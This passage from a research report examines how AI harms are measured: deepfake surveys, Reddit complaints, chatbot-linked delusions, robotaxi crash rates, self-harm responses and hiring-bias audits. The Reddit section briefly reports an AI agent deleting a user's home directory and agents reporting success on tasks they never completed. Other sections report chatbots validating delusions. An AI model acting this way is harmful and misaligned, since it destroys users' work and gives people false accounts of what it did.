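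One of the few figures for adults comes from a 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, in which 2.2% of respondents said they had at some point been victims of sexual deepfakes. The website Likelier uses this result to estimate lifetime risk. Malwarebytes (2026) reported that one in ten adults had had explicit images of them generated without their consent. The tools became much easier to use between the two surveys, but the surveys are too different to show a fivefold increase.

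The figures for young people vary even more:

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Someone turned their image into a sexual deepfake in the past year | Up to 4% |
| Spanish study | Young people in Spain | AI-generated naked images of them from before they turned 18 | About 20% |
| Steel | 557 people aged 13–17 in the US | Someone made a sexualized AI image of them without consent | 36.3% |
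| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13–17 in the US | They had seen sexualized AI imagery | 44% |

The first row comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) and the second from *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* also reports that very few of the young people in Spain considered what had happened to them abusive or illegal, so asking whether they had suffered "abuse" would have missed most of them.

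The 36.3% comes from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) and is probably too high to use as a national rate. In the same survey, 55.3% of the teenagers said they had made at least one image with a "nudification" tool, including images made with consent. *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* (Fowler) reports a much lower figure from the survey in the last row, in which nearly one in five teenagers had made sexualized AI imagery *or knew someone who had*. Common Sense Media's *Teens and Explicit Deepfakes in the Age of AI* dates that survey to fall 2025. Both samples were described as nationally representative of the same age group in the same country. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Steel calls his study exploratory, and someone should repeat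 it before a government relies on the result.

UNICEF's household surveys are a better basis for an estimate. UNICEF says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" such deepfakes, but only about 11,000 children took part, and it reached the total by applying each country's rate to its population of young internet users. Each rate depends on few cases, since 4% of a sample of 1,000 is 40 children and 1% is 10. With 10 cases in a simple random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

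Wrong answers matter more when a harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of children are victims and all of them say so, while 1% of the other children say yes by mistake or as a joke. The measured rate would be about 2%, and about half of the yes answers would be false.

Some victims will also say no, because they are ashamed or because nobody has told them that the images exist. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) covers a study that identified nearly 16% of the women then in the US Congress as victims. Politicians are unusually visible targets, so the 16% is a poor guide to the rate among other women. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, learned through Google that she was in sexual deepfakes. Many people with less public lives may never find out about deepfakes of themselves.

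Asking the people who make the images is a possible check, since they at least know the images exist. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which Umbach and colleagues asked 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US whether they had made, shared or threatened to share such images. People may not admit to it, and one person can make images of many victims.

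### What 1% means in people

A small percentage can still be a large number of people. In a country with 50 million adults, slightly fewer than the UK has, a harm that affects 1% of adults has 500,000 victims. That is about 300 times the number of entries in the AIID, which had fewer than 1,700 in September 2026, covering every kind of AI harm in every country.

Some database entries cover many victims. The OECD monitor's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) covers a year in which the volume of deepfakes reportedly grew by nearly 900%. Another, *AI Deepfake and Generative Content Cause Widespread Harm* (2026), covers consumers misled by fake reviews, women targeted by deepfake abuse and businesses that lost money to scams.

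*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations in which users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, for images. Software flagged 2,643 as possible sexual deepfakes, and researchers checked these by hand and judged 1,526 to be likely cases. In 57 of those, users said they were the person in the picture. That leaves 1,469 likely deepfakes of other people, which is almost as many as the total number of entries in the AIID. The number of victims may be lower, because several users can target the same woman.

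For children, the gap between survey estimates and identified victims is even larger. UNICEF estimates that there were 1.2 million child victims in one year, while NCMEC could identify only about 275 over two years. The two figures cover different countries, but even a tenth of UNICEF's estimate would be more than 400 times NCMEC's count.

### 575,000 posts on Reddit

Survey designers have to decide in advance which harms to ask about. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on what people had already written on Reddit. The team, most of them at Google, took 5.7 million posts from 1,000 of its forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harm, summarized them and sorted the complaints into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without an existing list of harms to follow.

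A Reddit post could go into several categories. User frustration was the largest, with 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Much of the frustration concerns subscriptions, lost work and other inconveniences that few people would call serious harm. In the AIID, by contrast, 38% of incidents are in MIT's domain for malicious actors and only 3% are in its domain for human-computer interaction.

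Other posts describe harms that a news-based database would probably miss:

- Delivery drivers and data labelers complained about pay algorithms that they found unpredictable and deceptive.
- Employees described managers who ordered them to use AI without understanding its limits, which left them to correct its mistakes.
- One user came back to find that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others found that agents had reported success on tasks they had never completed.
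- About 8,500 posts expressed grief over AI companions that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI first withdrew and then permanently retired its GPT-4o models.

A reporter might cover the anger at OpenAI but would be unlikely to write a separate story about each person who lost a companion. Rowe and colleagues could see the peaks within days, while database entries for slow harms often appear months late.

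Not all of the 575,000 posts describe realized harms, because the researchers included fears about the future if the writer was clearly distressed. One person had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, deleted the account and was terrified that the conversations would leak, though there was no sign that they had.

The filter also flagged posts that weren't relevant. When two researchers checked 50 of the flagged posts, only 70% described an AI harm. If that holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong there, although the later sorting was meant to remove some of them. The researchers also report that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts in their test, but the test used equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, and unflagged posts were far more numerous in the full set that the filter screened. One miss among the 50 unflagged posts in the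 test could mean up to 100,000 misses in the full set, though a single error is a very weak basis for an estimate.

The number of harm posts rose over the 18 months, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose the forums. They picked the 1,000 with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. That choice favors forums where complaints had recently become common and leaves out any where they had died down. More people were also using AI, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more harmful to each user.

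Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and harms to society, such as the concentration of power, appeared too rarely to have their own category. A ranking by number of posts would therefore put everyday annoyances first and largely leave out people who don't use Reddit, including many third parties.

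### 185 reports of delusions and other harm

The Human Line Project, a support group, collected more serious accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. People could report harm to their own mental health that they linked to a chatbot, or harm to somebody close to them. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates and reports with too little detail, leaving 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Pairs of clinicians then coded each one.

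They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 reports, was a belief that the AI was conscious. The consequences went well beyond the conversations:

| Outcome | Reports | Share of 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 105 | 57% |
| Relationship breakdown | 61 | 33% |
| Hospital admission | 39 | 21% |
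| Job loss | 31 | 17% |
| Loss of home | 17 | 9% |
| Loss of child custody | 5 | 3% |

Another four reports, all from people close to the victim, described a death by suicide. Journalists tend to hear about such cases when a family sues. They are much less likely to hear about a marriage that ended or a month in a psychiatric ward, and the people involved may not want them to.

First-hand and second-hand reports differ greatly. Isolation appeared in 84% of the second-hand reports but only 31% of the first-hand ones. People in the middle of a delusion may not notice how far they have withdrawn, or relatives may be more likely to report the worst cases. The form for relatives also asked directly about isolation, which may have raised their figure. But 21% of first-hand reports described chatbots encouraging harm, compared with 1% of second-hand ones, probably because relatives seldom see the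 conversations.

The reports cannot show that chatbots caused the harm. Morrin and colleagues had no way to verify the accounts or confirm a diagnosis. More than half of the people who reported their own experience had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, so some might have become ill anyway. The brief accounts were also difficult to code. The clinicians agreed in 71% of reports on whether delusions were present (kappa = 0.52), before a third rater settled the differences.

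Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The timing is only weak evidence that these changes contributed to the harm. The form opened in August and people typically reported about four months of symptoms, so many of the dates would probably have fallen in that period anyway.

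The reports also don't give a rate. Dividing 185 by ChatGPT's weekly users, about 900 million, would be meaningless because almost none of them would have known about the form. The table's percentages describe only people who contacted a support group about harm, so they don't mean that 21% of people with chatbot-related delusions, let alone 21% of chatbot users, go to the hospital.

A random survey could supply the missing rate, but only if it were very large. If a chatbot contributed to a hospital admission for one adult in 10,000, the UK survey of 3,513 people would probably not have found any cases. Researchers would need to question about 100,000 people to expect ten cases, yet the same rate in a country of 50 million adults would mean 5,000 admissions. Surveys of ordinary size therefore measure common harms much better than rare, severe ones, and researchers cannot question people who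 have died.

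## Measuring harm per use

Records of how people use AI systems can be far larger than any survey, and large enough to reveal harms that occur once in many thousands of uses. Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week. Dividing the harm by the amount of use also helps show whether a system has become more dangerous or only more popular.

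### Why a count can rise

The number of harms on record depends on three quantities:

recorded harms = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations about medicines in a year and gives harmful advice in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 in total. If one in 100 of those cases reaches a database, there are 10 entries. If the next year brings 20 entries, the advice may have been harmful twice as often, people may have asked about medicines twice as often, or journalists may have found twice the share of cases. The chatbot may even have become safer, since there would also be 20 entries if use quadrupled while the error rate halved.

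Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations. Their method starts with a question in a fixed form they call SORT, which specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in each of two periods, and places each estimate in one of four tiers according to the evidence behind it.

| Tier | Method | When to use it |
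|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | A regulator or platform has measured it directly |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | For example, a survey gives the rate and a census gives the population |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

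The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

### The formula and the four trajectories

If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the harm in the two periods, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the exposure, the trend in harm per exposure is:

ln(*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) − ln(*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁)

A positive result means harm grew faster than exposure, so harm per use rose. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) are the same size. If harm triples while exposure doubles, the result is 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, or a 50% increase in harm per use.

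The direction of this trend and the direction of exposure together give four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: respond urgently |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a trajectory does not show the absolute amount of harm. The rate can also fall without any improvement in safety. If millions of new users come to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets, harm per user drops, even though the chatbot is no safer for the people who confide in it.

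The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. If an estimate is 100 and its factor is 2, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 50 and 200. A computer draws many possible values for all four quantities, finds the trajectory for each draw and calculates a weight for each trajectory. A draw counts as "unclassifiable" if either trend is within 0.05 of zero, a change of less than about 5%. The method also moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. The analyst chooses the factors by judgment, so the weights look more exact than they are.

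Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a valid finding, because it shows that the public evidence is too weak to support even a direction. A regulator can use such gaps to decide which data to demand.

### Driverless cars

The evidence is unusually good for driverless cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes that send someone to the hospital, set off an airbag or cause specified property damage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 of these incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage. This is tier 1 evidence, although two companies sometimes report the same crash.

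Annual mileage had to be estimated from running totals published by an industry association: 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about 57 million miles for 2024. Extending the line through 2025 would have given too low a figure for a fast-growing industry, so the 2025 estimate is based on Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo reached 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, which implies about 170 million by the end of 2025. Dividing that by Waymo's estimated share of the industry gives an industry running total of about 300 million miles, including about 187 million in 2025.

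| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 537 | 1,021 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| Miles driven (millions) | 57 | 187 | 3.28 | 1.19 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58 | −0.55 |

The number of incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell by about 42%. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

The least certain input is Waymo's share. Waymo had driven about 49% of the industry's miles and accounted for 68% of the crash reports, and the researchers averaged the two. A share of crash reports is a good substitute for a share of miles only if every company crashes equally often per mile. Using 49% alone gives about 234 million miles in 2025 and a rate of 4.4, while using 68% alone gives about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. Both rates are well below 9.4, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds with either share.

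The 91% weight on "mitigating" is less certain because it depends on the uncertainty factor of 1.5 that the researchers gave mileage. With a factor of 2, the same formulas would give roughly 60% to "mitigating" and most of the rest to "unclassifiable".

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

A falling rate doesn't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate on trips without a human driver with benchmarks for people driving on surface streets. Its figures through June 2026 cover about 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo gives the result for all injury crashes, and its safety page gives the other two results. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

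| Type of crash, regardless of fault | Fewer crashes than benchmark | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 357 | 82% | About 435 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | About 58 | About 3 |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it covers many more crashes.

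Earlier results were similar. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's update at 170 million miles reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million miles. The results are not independent, since each total includes the earlier miles, but the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown.

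Waymo has a commercial interest in the comparison, though it must report its crashes to federal regulators. According to Quartz, the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore don't extend to rural highways or to other companies' cars.

The comparison also affects how driverless cars should rank among AI harms. The 1,021 incidents in 2025 are realized harms, but many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have traveled with a human driver. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents, although their own estimate does not. If Waymo's benchmark is accurate, its cars prevented more injuries than they caused. A ranking by gross harm could still rank them as more harmful than a system that hurts fewer people but prevents no harm.

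### Chatbots and self-harm

For chatbots, researchers have to rely largely on what the companies publish. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the 0.15% rate, about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) would have conversations with explicit signs.

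The 0.15% is also the basis for Mengesha and colleagues' estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the number of weekly US chatbot users. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the US, and its share of web traffic gives a rough allowance for other chatbots. The total rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
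2. Multiply by 0.15% and add up the weeks. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. Estimate the share of poor responses from OpenAI's tests of successive models. The researchers used 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiply the conversations by that share, month by month. This gives 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

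The share of these conversations with a poor response fell from 60% to 33%, while the total rose by about two-thirds. In logarithms, 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59. The weights are 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

The calculation multiplies exposure by test results, so it does not measure harm separately from exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% reflects only the improvement in OpenAI's test scores. Those scores are a poor guide to ordinary use because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The real share of poor responses was probably much lower than 60%.

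If all the scores were too high by the same factor, correcting them would lower both totals but leave the trend unchanged. However, the error may not be the same for every score. Clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, an earlier model, whereas the drop from 60% to 8% used in the estimate is an 87% reduction. The two results don't contradict each other, since the clinicians may have reviewed different conversations, but the improvement in ordinary use could have been much smaller than the estimate implies.

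Extending OpenAI's figures to other companies is also risky. OpenAI's share of users had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and are popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Persona chatbots tend to agree with users, so their responses could be considerably worse than ChatGPT's.

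The table below shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions. The first row is the published estimate, and the others are rough recalculations from the same user numbers.

| Assumption | Poor responses in 2024 | Poor responses in 2025 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 33% |
| Only ChatGPT improved, and other chatbots stayed at 60% | 2.4 million | 5.1 million | 60% | 43% |
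| GPT-4o's rate was about twice the October model's | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 17% | 14% |
| All the test scores were ten times too high | 0.24 million | 0.4 million | 6% | 3% |

The share falls and the total rises in every row, though the share barely changes in the third. The totals differ by more than a factor of ten, so the estimate is much better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

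OpenAI measured the 0.15% only once, in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years, so their estimate of exposure tripled only because the number of users tripled. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, actual exposure more than tripled. OpenAI also warns that catching enough of the real cases means its detection system will produce some false alarms.

The annual totals also hide a large fall in the second half of 2025. The researchers' own inputs give about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. On these assumptions, the weekly number was back to about its January 2024 level by the end of 2025, despite seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within one period.

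Finally, a poor response doesn't necessarily cause an injury. OpenAI's measure covers any response that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines, which could mean anything from encouraging suicide to leaving out a crisis line. Its expert reviewers agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate also counts conversations rather than people, so one person who is suicidal for months can appear many times. Nobody has published how many of these conversations ended in self-harm. The 4 million poor responses therefore can't be compared directly with 1,021 crash reports.

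Newer publications don't fill the gap. According to OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting, mentions no rate of suicidal conversations or poor responses.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found continuing failures in independent tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Either way, the tests show that a safeguard can fail, but they don't measure how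 often it fails for real families.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Each conversation received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information is severe. For value judgments, a severe case is a user who systematically leaves moral decisions to the AI. For actions, it is a user who hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

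| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the most common type at mild and moderate severity but the rarest at the severe level.

Even rare problems add up. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

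The choice of exposure makes a large difference here too. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was very rare, while the rate in conversations about relationships and lifestyle was about 8%. If Claude attracted more programmers, the overall rate would fall even if the rate in relationship conversations stayed the same. A SORT question limited to conversations about relationships would avoid that problem.

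The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for harm had been realized. For example, a user might write that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me", or describe breaking off a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%). They found no signs of distorted value judgments.

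Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision don't return to the chatbot to complain. That is likely, but classification errors could also make the figures too high. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, it would produce about as many false cases of distorted beliefs as the total they found. Their validation can't rule out this error rate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

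The trend is harder to interpret. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't explain the whole increase.

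However, people choose which conversations to rate. As models improved, users may have sent fewer complaints about basic errors, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more open about their problems. The increase began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not identify a cause.

User ratings are also a poor way to detect this kind of harm. People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for it more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but not when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company relying on complaints would therefore tend to miss people who still believed what the chatbot had told them.

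The rates apply only to Claude, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the study. Comparable results from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI would improve the self-harm estimate more than adjusting its assumptions any further.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

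Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many people US state and local police wrongly arrest each year because facial recognition misidentifies them. They could not classify the trend because they lacked good figures for either the arrests or the use of the technology.

The only available sources on arrests were the AI Incident Database and the American Civil Liberties Union's list. The two conflict, and both depend on cases that reached a court or the press.

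The best measure of exposure would be the number of arrests that began with a facial-recognition lead, but nobody publishes it. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs. The researchers instead used the share of jurisdictions whose police have the technology. That share was 20% in a sample of 268 cities in 2020, and the researchers extended earlier trends to estimate 24% in 2022 and 27% in 2024, with a range of 20% to 41% for 2024.

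This measure is a poor guide to how much police search, because a city counts once whether its police run ten searches a year or ten thousand. Police searches on one commercial service doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the estimated share of jurisdictions rose by only two percentage points.

For 2022 and 2024, the formula gives opposite answers depending on the source for arrests:

- With the lowest estimates based on the AI Incident Database, arrests rise from 6 to 15. The trend is 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80, which would be "escalating".
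- With the American Civil Liberties Union's cases, arrests stay at two. The trend is 0 − 0.12 = −0.12, which would be "mitigating".

Abstaining was the right decision because picking either source would have meant basing a confident label on a handful of cases. The original question also compared 2024 with 2025, and neither source included arrests from 2025. Police departments could settle much of this by publishing how many searches they run, how many lead to an arrest and how many of those arrests prove to be mistakes.

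Deliberate misuse is even harder to express as a rate, because attackers do not report their attempts and victims seldom report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In one set of industry reports, recorded data breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop probably reflects which organizations contributed data that year.

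They also abstained from classifying deepfake investment scams, because the FBI's complaint data cover some of the victims but not the people who saw a scam and ignored it. They did classify voice-cloning fraud, but only by measuring exposure as the population that scammers could target. That measure can show whether the average person's risk of losing money is rising, but not whether scammers are making more calls or succeeding more often with each one.

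## Audits and experiments on harms that victims cannot see

Crash reports and chatbot logs cover harms that somebody can recognize in a single case. Other harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, appear only when an analyst compares thousands of decisions, so a rejected applicant, who sees just one, cannot detect them.

The people who use the software often miss the pattern too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone independently evaluated it. A later check against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not notice the overall pattern.

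### Paired tests and outcome audits

In a paired test, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for one trait, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job ads with fictitious resumes. Resumes with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Since nothing else differed systematically, the names must have caused the gap. Researchers now send such pairs to software as well as to employers.

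An outcome audit compares real decisions with what happened later. If two groups of patients receive the same risk score and one group turns out to be sicker, the score understates that group's needs. This method requires internal records, which companies seldom share, but it can find bias that a paired test would miss. For example, software that never receives a patient's race will give the same answer when a tester changes the race, even if other data lead it to treat racial groups differently.

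### A health care algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers, Mullainathan and colleagues published the best-known outcome audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, in 2019. They studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had scores, diagnoses, test results and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

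The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicted cost understated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

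To estimate the gap, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had a say in who joined, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

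The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers and the company were still working on a version for hospitals.

### Hiring systems in actual use

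Hiring audits can rarely compare decisions with later outcomes, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Most compare selection rates instead:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if chance is unlikely to explain it.

For Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the vendor pymetrics supplied records of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Its software recommends applicants according to how they play online games. Pooled across all jobs, its recommendations pass the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had reported. The results look different when the analysts examine each position separately:

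| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Share of the group's applications | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling results across jobs can hide bias because a job that favors a group offsets one that disfavors it. Applicants rejected for one job don't benefit when another job favors their group.

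These figures probably understate the problem, since about 60% of applicants had no race on record and the analysis excluded positions where too few applicants had one recorded. But Bommasani and colleagues don't know whom the employers eventually hired or how well the rejected applicants would have performed. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

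The records also show a harm that no single employer could have noticed. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analyzed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency from September 2017 to September 2022. Agency staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then choose a shortlist. Overall, men and women fared about equally. But in mid-salary jobs the impact ratio for women was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, though there were only 285 of them.

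Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Their complete absence suggests a filter or a fault in the records more than many individual judgments. The audit can't establish the cause, because the agency doesn't record whom the platform leaves out, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. The gaps between groups may therefore come from the software, the staff or differences between candidates, and it would be wrong to count them all as AI harm. The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year could have been misleading.

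### Tests of language models alone

Paired tests of language models give conflicting results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, said "yes" to only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and to only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favored women.

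Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested eight AI platforms with matched resumes and found that racial and gender bias persisted in some roles and for some combinations of traits. Several platforms that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would pass a paired test, so finding no gap between groups is not enough to show that a tool treats people well.

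The results of Gao and colleagues don't contradict the pymetrics audit. Their test measures the reaction to a name, while pymetrics scores games and could produce unequal results without one. The results also don't show how employers' tools behave, because a commercial product may rank applicants instead of answering yes or no, use different instructions or leave the final choice to a person.

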